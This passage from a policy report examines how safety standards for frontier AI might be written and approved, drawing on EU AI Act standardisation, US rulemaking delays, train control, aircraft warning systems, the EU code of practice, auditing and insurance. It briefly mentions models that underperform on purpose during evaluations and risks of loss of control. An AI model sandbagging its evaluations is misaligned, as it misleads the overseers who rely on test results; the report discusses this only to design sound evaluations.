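Companies can also influence a standard by helping to write it. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act will cover high-risk uses of AI rather than frontier models as such. But the dispute about who writes these standards would probably recur on any committee that set limits for frontier models.

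Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The group called the standards work "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". Because these standards have legal effects, it wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025.

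The European Commission replied that active participation by industry was reasonable because technical standards need industry expertise and companies will be their main users. It denied that industry outnumbers everyone else. A questionnaire by a task group within the committee had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of its members.

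Counts of the committee's members are limited evidence of industry influence. The Commission says it has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. An "independent" expert might be a consultant with clients in the industry. Even an accurate count would not show who writes the drafts or who can afford to attend meetings for years. The Commission acknowledges that public-interest groups struggle with the length and cost of the process, though EU grants cover most of their costs. The consumer group ANEC, for example, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all kinds of standards.

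The complainants haven't shown that companies weakened any particular requirement either, and they could hardly show this without the minutes. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from outside the official minutes. The Commission also argues that releasing preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It adds, correctly, that drafts have no legal effect until the Official Journal cites them, but the committee has made most of the important choices by then.

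The Commission has some control over the result. Its officials attend the meetings without a vote, and it can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law. It has already judged ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirements because the standard and the Act treat risk differently. Companies that already follow the standard would presumably have preferred to use it. Publishing the experts' affiliations would take little effort compared with this kind of review, and it would let outsiders check the claim that more than half of the experts come from outside industry.

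### Developers who ask for rules

Developers also have reasons to want a standard. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for testing frontier models. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American brokers under government oversight. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release.

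OpenAI called for mandatory national rules that month. It also backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Elon Musk suggested that competitors, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. That would give each company a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them, and it would let each company see a competitor's unreleased product.

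In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei calls for evaluators inside companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. His second essay sets out principles for legislation, including independently audited risk assessments. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance with it to protect a company from lawsuits.

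The main reason offered for common rules is that they let companies compete on equal terms, which is worth $60 million to each company in the two-company example. Another is trust, because an incident at one developer can drive customers away from all of them, so a careful company gains when a careless one has to improve. A standard could also make insurance easier to buy, because an insurer could use a developer's test results to price its risk.

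According to Amodei, reputation can spread good practice without any rule. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work for practices that recruits can see and care about, but it would do less for details such as the length of a test or the wording of a threshold.

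The White House accord, in which six companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, also relies heavily on reputation. NPR took the document as a sign that the government would not regulate for now. The accord resembles the carmakers' commitment, but the carmakers promised a measurable result by a fixed year, which let the NTSB show that the result was too weak. Descriptions of the accord mention no test result that a model must achieve, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

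### Whose rules

Some people suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit them. Testing has fixed costs, which are a greater burden on small companies. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CPSC Seeks Comments on Its Proposed Safety Standard* (2023) gives an estimate of $100,000 to $700,000 to redesign each table saw model. To recover $700,000, a manufacturer would have to add $7 to the price of each saw if it sold 100,000 of a model, or $350 if it sold 2,000. Similarly, the $20 million test in the two-company example is 4 percent of the $500 million each company earns, but would be 40 percent for a competitor earning $50 million.

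An established company can also propose that the law require what it already does. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit evaluators, so a law requiring this would require relatively little change from them and would bind competitors that have made no such promise. Such a law could still be a good one. SawStop's saw protected fingers even though the company wanted to profit from a table saw rule.

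Amodei's position on lawsuits and state laws would leave Anthropic open to damages and stricter rules, which a company that mainly wanted protection would try to avoid. The attempt to control what evaluators publish suggests the company does want protection. thezvi adds that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies can write one document to satisfy the law and follow another in practice.

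Most of the proposals cover who should test models in more detail than what should happen when a model fails. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She also wants standards for measurement, a way to report failures to people outside the company and a duty to fix what evaluators find. That duty would burden developers the most, since it could delay a release for months. An industry body would have to impose it on its own founding companies.

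## Approval procedures: cost tests, consensus and comment

If an industry body will not make its members fix what evaluators find, a government could, but it would first have to take the rule through an approval procedure. American regulators usually have to compare costs with benefits, send the draft to a central office for review, answer public comments and be ready to defend the final text in court. European standards bodies need broad agreement among their members. Any of these steps can delay a standard after engineers have finished their part. The table saw rule, for example, had a testable criterion for at least eight years before the CPSC withdrew the rule.

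### What slows OSHA down

GAO asked officials and outside experts why OSHA takes more than seven years on average to set a standard. They said the main causes were procedural requirements added since 1980, shifting priorities and an unusually strict form of court review. Secondary causes were a shortage of data and caution after defeats in court. These are informed opinions, and GAO did not calculate how many months each cause added, although officials gave estimates for a few steps.

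OSHA has to show that employers in every affected industry can carry out a standard and stay profitable. Its staff visit workplaces to find out, but usually only those where the employer agrees. If they need an industry-wide survey, designing it and getting approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) takes at least a year. If a standard would significantly affect many small businesses, OSHA must also consult a panel of them, which adds about eight months. After publishing a proposal, the agency holds hearings before a judge, who may let participants cross-examine one another's witnesses.

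OMB also reviews the draft before OSHA proposes it and again before OSHA finalizes it. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* mentions a worker safety rule that spent three years in OMB review, but warns against generalizing from such anecdotes.

OSHA's priorities shift because its heads typically stay for about three years, so work on an average standard outlasts two of them. A new priority can also take staff away from other standards. In the late 1990s, OSHA hurried to finish a standard on ergonomics, meant to prevent injuries from repetitive or awkward work. A new standard usually gets about five people, but OSHA assigned nearly 50 full-time staff from its standards office to this one, which took staff away from several others. It issued the final text a year after the proposal, and Congress then annulled the standard.

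Courts ask more of OSHA than of most agencies. They normally strike down a federal rule only if it is arbitrary or breaks the law, but OSHA must support its standards with "substantial evidence". In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, because OSHA had not shown that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit. OSHA took seven years to issue a permanent replacement.

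The agency also lost a case about asbestos, a far better-known hazard. It can issue an emergency standard that takes effect at once, but must replace it within six months. In 1983 it lowered the asbestos limit this way, estimating from long-term studies that six months of lower exposure would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. A court found the estimate too uncertain and invalidated the standard. By then, courts had blocked all or part of five of OSHA's nine emergency standards, and the agency had not issued another when GAO reported in 2012.

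These burdens come largely from OSHA's statute, so they do not apply equally to every regulator. Congress itself listed 187 hazardous air pollutants and told the EPA to regulate their sources, so the EPA does not have to prove that each one is dangerous before it sets a standard.

### Automatic train control before and after the law

A cost test helped delay automatic train control, but it explains less of the 50-year lag than one might expect. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* traces American requirements for simpler versions to a 1922 order covering 49 railroads and about 5,000 miles of track. From 1947, any railroad that ran trains at 80 miles per hour or more had to have automatic controls or signals in the driver's cab.

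In August 1969 two trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, after an engineer failed to follow an instruction to yield, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. finally has a system to prevent deadly rail accidents* (2021). In response, the National Transportation Safety Board asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) in 1970 to "study the feasibility" of requiring automatic control where passenger trains have to meet other trains. The FRA reviewed its signal rules in 1983 and saw no compelling reason to change the 80-mile threshold.

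The NTSB made a much firmer request in 1997, after a collision at Silver Spring, Maryland. It asked the FRA to require automatic control on all track used by commuter and intercity passenger trains. The FRA replied that the technology was expensive and that passenger railroads could gain little unless freight railroads, which own much of the track, also invested in it. It also argued that if the cost forced passenger railroads to cut services, people would travel by less safe means. In 2004 the agency told Congress that the costs still exceeded the direct safety benefits, but that it expected the equipment to become cheaper.

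In 2009, the FRA estimated that equipping the railroads would cost more than $10 billion and that maintenance would cost another $850 million a year. Preventing accidents would be worth $90 million a year. Over 20 years, without discounting, costs would total at least $27 billion and safety benefits $1.8 billion, a ratio of 15 to 1. The requirement would have failed the test even if the equipment had been free, because maintenance alone would cost more than nine times the benefits.

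The FRA had a reasonable case. In the ten years to February 2016, 7,695 people died in American rail accidents. About 95 percent of them were trespassing on the tracks or using road crossings, and only 75 were passengers. The Congressional Research Service suggests that sensors at crossings might do more for safety than preventing train collisions. Train control could also bring larger business benefits, which the FRA put at up to $4 billion a year from smoother scheduling and lower fuel use, but only with a more advanced system that tracks every train continuously. No American railroad chose to install that system for the mandate.

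Congress did not have to apply a cost test. Legislators introduced a bill after a 2005 collision in which leaking chlorine killed nine people. On 12 September 2008 a commuter train ran into a freight train at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people, and the president signed the mandate into law 34 days later. Jerry Ellig, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, found no analysis of costs, benefits or alternatives in the congressional hearings and committee reports on the law.

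The table separates the wait for a law from the work that followed it.

| Period | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 to October 2008 | about 38 years | studies, requests and refusals |
| October 2008 to January 2010 | 1 year 3 months | FRA writes the rule |
| January 2010 to December 2015 | 5 years 11 months | railroads install equipment up to the first deadline |
| December 2015 to December 2020 | 5 years | extensions for installation and testing |

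Cost cannot explain all of the first 38 years, since the 1970 request was only for a study. The NTSB asked for a requirement in 1997. The law came 11 years later and took another 12 years to carry out.

Those 12 years went into engineering and coordination. The law described what the equipment had to prevent, and the FRA let railroads choose their own systems. But trains regularly run on other companies' track, so each system had to work with the others. The railroads covered, 37 according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), also needed radio frequencies, which were scarce in cities. At a forum in February 2013, an FRA official could name only four railroads that might be on schedule.

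In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railroads that had installed all their equipment. Five months earlier, an Amtrak train had entered a 50-mile-per-hour curve in Philadelphia at 106, derailed and killed eight passengers. The NTSB concluded that train control would have prevented the accident. The NTSB investigated 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that it believes the technology could have prevented.

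By 2018 the FRA's cost estimate had risen to about $14 billion, although the agency had hoped the equipment would get cheaper. Waiting may still have saved the railroads some spending on early systems they would have had to replace.

### The dispute over procedural delay

Legal scholars have argued for more than thirty years about whether cases like these are typical. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that added procedures, required analyses and outside review had made federal rulemaking rigid and slow, a problem scholars call "ossification". He also saw evidence that agencies were starting to avoid rulemaking by setting policy in less public ways. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Human Cost of Regulatory Ossification*, McGarity blames presidents, Congress and the courts, whose close scrutiny forces agencies to document the technical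 basis of every rule at length.

The strongest challenge comes from *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012), which measured the time from proposal to final text for rules that the Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990. Until 1975, the department finished about 90 percent of its successful proposals within a year. From 1976, it finished about 65 percent within a year and needed roughly two years to reach 90 percent.

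Rulemaking had therefore become slower, but few rules took long enough to support the claim that it was paralyzed. Only 17, less than 1 percent, took five years or more. The share of proposals the department completed also barely changed, from nearly 89 percent in the early period to nearly 88 percent in the later one.

Yackee and Yackee also examined what the public gained from the extra time. The average proposal from the National Park Service grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, and the average final rule from 849 to 4,014. A typical final rule from 1959 stated that the agency had considered all relevant matters, without naming any. By 1986, a rule on signs and structures in a Washington park included almost 6,000 words responding to comments.

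Other studies also suggest that procedural requirements do little to slow rules down. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, although the effect could fade or reverse for older proposals. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an earlier study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between OMB review and how long a rule took. In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025), 1,460 heads of state agencies reported issuing numerous rules, apparently quickly. That survey is weaker evidence than dates from an official register because it relies on officials' accounts of their own work.

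Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Interior study measured the wrong period and the wrong rules. He wrote openly as a longtime supporter of the ossification argument. He first objects that much of the work comes before a rule is proposed. He cites a study of 90 EPA air pollution rules, which took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. At the same ratio, an Interior rule that took two years after its proposal would have taken more than seven in total.

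Pierce's second objection is that most rules are routine, and nobody disputes that agencies can settle uncontroversial matters quickly. His claim is about the hundred or so rules a year with large economic effects. He concedes that nobody had studied enough of those rules to produce reliable statistics, and that most of the evidence came from studies of one or a few cases.

Pierce gives an example of what an agency can do without these burdens: the board Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. The board could make rules and license operators. It had to state its reasons, but it faced no other required procedure, and no court could review its decisions. Within five years it had taken the steps needed to reduce the explosions.

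GAO's list of OSHA standards provides some of the data that Pierce says is missing, because it covers every significant standard from one agency and measures time from before the proposal. The list supports his view that rulemaking is slow. OSHA took an average of 39 months from proposal to final rule, longer than about 90 percent of Interior's rules in the later period. The list gives less support to his explanation for the delay. If accumulating procedures were the main cause, OSHA should have kept getting slower, but it was faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s. This is weak evidence against his explanation, though, because the list includes only ten standards from the 2000s.

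The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Procedure seems to add months to ordinary rules and probably adds years to rules that powerful groups oppose, although nobody has measured how many. The studies can't include rules that agencies never proposed because they expected a fight. A binding limit on frontier models would affect some of the world's most valuable companies, so Pierce's small group of contested rules is a better comparison than ordinary rules.

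### The late European standards for the AI Act

The European Union set its AI deadlines in law before it had the standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, which was still under negotiation. An article in The European Files lists the ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

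These standards are for high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use, such as screening job applicants or controlling a safety function in a lift. A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model could apply the standards to the tool, but they include no tests for the model itself. The model's developer has separate duties.

| Step | Date | Time since the request |
|---|---|---|
| Commission requests the standards | May 2023 | |
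| AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | 1 year 3 months |
| First delivery date, missed | April 2025 | 1 year 11 months |
| Standards bodies adopt exceptional measures | October 2025 | 2 years 5 months |
| High-risk duties due to begin under the original Act | August 2026 | 3 years 3 months |
| Standards bodies' later target | last quarter of 2026 | about 3 years 6 months |
| New start for listed high-risk uses | December 2027 | 4 years 7 months |
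| New start for AI in regulated products | August 2028 | 5 years 3 months |

The first deadline was not very realistic. It gave the committee 23 months to cover ten subjects, while ISO's default for a single standard is up to 36 months. The committee also had to start from a draft law and adjust its work when legislators settled the text. Delivery at the end of 2026 would miss the Commission's timetable, but that pace would be normal for standards.

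Slides from 2025, published by the Council of the EU, give further reasons. The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, and the committee wanted agreement among many different interests. The work had also attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that more than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in a meeting in Norway in May 2025, and that national committees had over 1,000 more specialists. More participants bring more knowledge, but also more objections that need answers.

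On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects that were not part of the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote on a draft.

Two weeks later the boards adopted what they called an exceptional package. Under the first measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The second measure allowed a draft that won the public enquiry vote to go straight to publication, skipping the formal vote that members normally hold after the committee has revised the text in response to comments.

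MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several of the people most involved immediately opposed the package. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, reports that committee members warned the package could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

The small drafting group is the easier measure to defend, because three hundred people are too many to draft text together and national bodies would still comment on the group's drafts. But experts who were not already active would lose influence, and they are likely to include people from organisations that cannot afford years of meetings. That would add to existing complaints about industry's influence on the committee.

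Dropping the formal vote carries more risk. Members vote in the enquiry before the committee has dealt with their comments, so they would no longer approve the changes made afterwards. This would matter little if the changes were minor, but if a draft had attracted thousands of comments, the published text could differ considerably from the one members had supported.

The first draft, on quality management, went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. Publication of the requested standards by December 2026 is unconfirmed. Once published, a standard creates a presumption of conformity only if the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The committee also began an overview document in October 2025, which will not create a presumption of conformity. According to the German standards body DIN, this document is for organisations that provide high-risk systems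 and contains neither guidance nor requirements.

High-risk duties were to begin in August 2026, but the slides from 2025 projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Because of the delay, companies would have had to comply before they could read the standards, or within weeks of getting them. Their alternative would have been to defend a method of their own.

The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law delayed duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. It delayed duties for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as lifts and toys, by a year to 2 August 2028.

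If the standards bodies met their target, companies would have about a year to apply the standards before the first of these dates. During the postponement, job applicants and borrowers go without protections that the EU had already enacted. The new dates are fixed, so the same problem will return if the standards are not ready in 2027.

### Which hurdles a frontier standard would meet

A voluntary American standard would avoid most of these hurdles. NIST takes public comments on its guidance but does not have to prove in court that developers can afford to follow it. Changing priorities are the greater risk to such a standard. The centre that tests frontier models has had three names in three years, and AI 800-1, which it began under its first name, has no confirmed version later than January 2025.

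A binding federal rule would probably need a cost test, and the usual method fits frontier models badly. The FRA could count past collisions and put a value on each. For a catastrophe that has never happened, an agency could only calculate how much the rule would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose required testing costs developers *C* a year in total, a catastrophe would cause damage *D*, and testing lowers its yearly probability by *r*. The rule passes if

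*r* × *D* > *C*

If *C* is $300 million and *D* is $300 billion, *r* must be more than 1 in 1,000. An expert who thinks testing would lower the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would calculate benefits of five times the costs. One who thinks it would lower the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 would calculate costs of 20 times the benefits. No accident record can show which of them is right. A court might also distrust either estimate, as the asbestos court distrusted OSHA's, although that case concerned a special emergency power and a stricter form of review than most agencies face.

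Pierce explains that courts reject a rule if the proposal did not adequately foreshadow the final text, or if the agency did not disclose the studies it relied on. These requirements protect the public from surprises and did little harm when agencies regulated fuel tanks, but they would be unusually awkward for AI. If an agency proposed a particular benchmark and models mastered it during the comment period, replacing it could require a new proposal and another round of comments. The agency could reduce that risk by proposing a method for choosing and replacing the tasks instead of naming them.

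Congress could skip the cost test, as it did after Chatsworth. State legislatures can do the same, which is one reason California could act so quickly. Railroads took 12 years to comply, but they had to install radios along 60,000 miles of track. AI developers already run evaluations, so a law could apply to them within months if it specified a usable test.

The European experience is more directly relevant, since the EU would probably ask the same bodies to write a harmonised standard for frontier models. Such a standard would apply to far fewer companies than the high-risk standards do, so its drafters could consult all of them. However, the drafters would have less established science to work from, and a committee would struggle to vote on a limit its members do not yet know how to measure.

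## Ways to shorten the path, and what they cost

Regulators sometimes issue safety rules quickly. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain west of Washington, DC, killing all 92 people aboard. Seventeen days later, the FAA signed a rule requiring large jet and turboprop airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. Airlines had less than a year to install it.

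### Ground proximity warnings

The FAA could sign so soon because it had proposed the rule on 12 September, eleven weeks before the crash. The dates in the rule itself, FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, show that the public had already commented on the proposal, and 18 of the 31 comments were in favour. AOPA's *Breaking the Chain*, an article in a pilots' magazine, nevertheless credits the crash with finally spurring the agency to act.

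A working device also existed. The engineer Don Bateman had begun developing it in the late 1960s. It used the aircraft's radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below. According to AOPA, a few airlines had installed it voluntarily by the early 1970s.

The FAA had only recently become willing to require such a device. The NTSB recommended developing one in November 1971, and in a report dated 29 December it asked the FAA to require one in every airliner (NTSB, 1971). The FAA replied that existing instruments and procedures were adequate if crews kept "proper cockpit disciplines". In April 1972 the NTSB pointed out that discipline had already broken down in several crashes, when something unusual distracted the crew from watching the altitude. By September 1974 the FAA had changed its position. The final rule came three years and one month after the first recommendation,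 less than half the time it took for the 25-hour voice recorder.

The FAA issued its rule before it had a detailed test. The rule described what the system had to do, such as work at any height below 2,500 feet and warn the crew with both a sound and a light, without any action on their part. The agency approved designs one at a time while it wrote a proper performance standard. It added that standard on 1 May 1975, in an amendment also titled *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, and gave airlines permission to keep already installed equipment until January 1977.

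The crash mostly made the rule more urgent. The final rule gave airlines less time to install the systems than the proposal had, and the FAA cited recent accidents as a reason to install them as soon as possible.

The haste had some drawbacks. By October 1975 the airlines' trade association expected only 78.5 percent of its members' aircraft to be ready on time, and the FAA allowed individual extensions of up to six months. NTSB (1975) welcomed the rule but noted that it required no alarm for an aircraft that sank below the radio beam guiding it to the runway. More than half of major airline accidents in the previous five years had happened during the approach. The FAA required that alarm from June 1976.

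The early systems also gave many false warnings, so crews ignored them or wasted time deciding whether to believe them. Because the systems looked only downward, they gave little notice of a cliff ahead. A version that compares the aircraft's satellite position with a terrain map arrived in the 1990s, and the FAA issued a rule on it in March 2000. Waiting for that version would have taken over twenty years. In the meantime, the first systems substantially reduced the number of such crashes, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*.

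An accident involving a frontier model could make a regulator just as willing, but the regulator would still need a measurement, and for most dangerous abilities nobody has the equivalent of Bateman's device. The other ways to save time also have to shorten the earlier steps.

### Deadlines with and without a default

A statutory deadline mainly addresses slow approval procedures. It gives an agency a reason to keep staff on a rule when its leadership or priorities change, and it gives outsiders grounds to sue if the rule is late. OSHA finished standards that had deadlines much faster than average. That comparison may overstate how much deadlines help, because Congress and the courts could have imposed them on standards that were already well advanced.

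A deadline is easy to miss if nothing happens when it passes. NHTSA missed its deadline for impaired-driving technology, and carmakers carried on as before. They had no reason to help the agency finish on time.

A default rule specifies what will apply if the agency is late. In 1984 Congress set dates after which companies could no longer dispose of listed hazardous wastes on land unless the EPA had issued treatment standards for them. Companies that produced the waste therefore needed the standards, and the EPA issued the last scheduled group in May 1990, the month of its deadline. Congress did something similar when it required airliners by law to carry 25-hour recorders instead of waiting for the FAA's rule.

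For frontier models, a law could give an agency two years to set a standard for testing cyber abilities. If the agency missed the deadline, developers would have to give outside evaluators 20 business days with every new model before release. An inspector could check whether developers followed this default rule without knowing how to measure the danger. Developers would also want a standard to replace the rule, since a good one might let them release a low-risk model sooner.

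The default that applies when a deadline is missed has to be unpleasant enough to make companies cooperate but bearable enough that the legislature will let it take effect. Congress extended the train control deadline when most railroads could not meet it, and the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI when the standards were late. Companies that expect a postponement may prepare less, which makes the postponement more likely.

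A deadline also cannot supply missing scientific evidence. An agency that must publish by a fixed date may issue a vague rule or one that a court will overturn, as happened to OSHA's standard for air contaminants, which took 15 months to develop.

### Provisional limits and planned revisions

A regulator that cannot wait for the research to finish can set a provisional criterion and a date for revising it. The FAA did this with ground proximity warnings, although it does not seem to have planned all the revisions in advance.

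This burdened early adopters. One commenter complained that the May 1975 standard penalised airlines that had fitted warning systems before any rule required them, because they would have to modify or replace equipment that had already been proven in service. The FAA considered the burden reasonable, but a company that has seen this happen may wait for the final version next time.

*A Case Study of Planned Adaptation in Aviation* (Vascik, Oye and McCray, 2014) describes a more permanent arrangement, in which a regulator routinely reviews its rules as knowledge improves and a separate body is responsible for producing that knowledge. In American transport, that body is the NTSB. The law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer its recommendations within 90 days and to report on each of them to Congress every year.

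The evidence that this arrangement made flying safer is suggestive at best. Accident rates were already falling before the NTSB became fully independent in 1974, and faster than they fell afterward. Vascik and colleagues rely on examples such as turbine disk failures that killed nobody. They argue that without an investigator, these failures would not have attracted enough attention to change the rules. That seems plausible. But a regulator that must answer an investigator's recommendations does not have to act on them, as the 25-hour recorder shows. Accident rates for small commuter and business aircraft also stayed about six times higher than for airlines.

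A standard for frontier models would need much more frequent revisions, because difficult benchmarks now last only a year or two. Each set of test tasks could have an expiry date, perhaps 12 months after publication, and a technical body could replace the tasks without a new approval procedure. Developers would be somewhat less certain which tests they would have to pass, and results from different years would be harder to compare.

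### Getting a draft sooner

Committees lose time before they have a text to discuss. In 2025 NIST started a pilot project to write preliminary standards, which it calls zero drafts. NIST collects ideas from anyone interested, makes each draft as complete as it can, and hands it to a private standards body to develop further. In July 2025 it published an outline for a zero draft on testing and evaluating AI.

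NIST could shorten the preliminary stage, which can take up to 24 months at ISO, by writing a "zero draft" for the standards committee to start from. This also lets people comment who couldn't take part in years of committee meetings. But the committee still has to reach agreement and can rewrite the draft completely. A zero draft helps least when experts disagree about what to measure, because NIST then has to leave the disagreement in the text or choose a side without the authority to settle it.

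Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the European Commission can write its own technical requirements, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards. Common specifications have nearly the same legal effect as harmonised standards, including the presumption of conformity. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements. This power applies to the duties of frontier developers as well as to high-risk systems.

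The Commission can bypass a deadlocked or company-captured committee by adopting common specifications, and the threat of this may make the committee work faster. The EU has long used common specifications for diagnostic tests, such as those that screen donated blood for HIV, where laboratories knew how to measure a test's errors. For frontier models, the Commission would lack the same measurements as the committee and have fewer engineers to develop them. Standards bodies might also put less effort into a draft they expect the Commission to replace.

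### The EU's code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing yet to a fast standard for evaluating frontier models. The AI Act's duties for developers of these models were due to begin on 2 August 2025, before any harmonised standard could be ready. The Commission's AI Office therefore appointed independent experts to write the code, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on the drafts.

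Work on the code began on 30 September 2024. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and the final text on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after they started and about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. As a fallback, the Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules if no adequate code was ready by August.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

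The chapter says an evaluation's result should reflect the model and not a fault in the test, hold in realistic conditions, and be reproducible by others. Elicitation should match what realistic attackers could do and be strong enough to expose a model that underperforms on purpose. Evaluators should get adequate time, staff, computing power and access. Developers must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched early and found nobody suitable.

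Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report with its results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The developer defines its own measurable risk tiers and decides which are acceptable. The code therefore shares the main weakness of California's SB 53, although the AI Office can question the developer's reasoning.

The code repeatedly requires methods to be at least "state of the art". The advantage of this wording is that the requirement becomes stricter as methods improve, without anyone having to amend the text. But the code does not list which methods qualify. A developer could probably defend any of METR's three ways of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol as state of the art, so two honest developers could follow the code and get results that can't be compared.

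Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it meets the Act's duties until a harmonised standard exists, but it gets no presumption of conformity. A developer that does not sign has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. From August 2026, the Commission could impose fines under the Act of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

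Companies that had signed the code by the start of August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

By comparison, the harmonised standards for high-risk AI were due about three and a half years after the Commission asked for them, on the standards bodies' later timetable. The code took nine months, partly because its drafters did not need the votes of national standards bodies or have to write a test procedure. That was long enough to agree on what a good evaluation looks like. The code leaves out the tests and limits, which usually take committees and researchers longest, so a laboratory could use it to check an evaluation plan for omissions but could not run a test from it.

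### Auditors and insurers

Independent auditors could make up for some of that vagueness by judging each case. They also address the problem that developers control the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors get secure access to confidential information and examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. Auditors would check the company's claims and could choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

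The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the developer tells the auditor. The next requires more access, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so auditors still have to trust the developer to some extent.

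Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, since a change to a model can make a conclusion misleading within days. They acknowledge that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, they propose a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. That would help, but the body would need a standard to judge the auditors by. Several contributors work for organisations that test models or products, including METR, Apollo and UL Solutions, which could gain work from mandatory audits.

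Insurers have a more direct interest in a good standard, because they pay when it fails. They can charge a company a premium now for damages it might owe later, and lower that premium if the company passes a test.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that insurers could make a recognised voluntary standard hard to avoid, without any new law, by refusing to cover AI agents that have not passed an audit against it. They point to the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

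Insurers usually start with limited cover and expand it as they learn from claims. Trout and colleagues expect this to fail for frontier AI because the claims would involve models that are already obsolete. They want insurers to set prices from evaluation results instead, much as some already use simulated attacks to price cyber insurance. Insurers would then need the reliable evaluations that are missing, but they could use an imperfect test to adjust prices long before a regulator could use one to ban a release.

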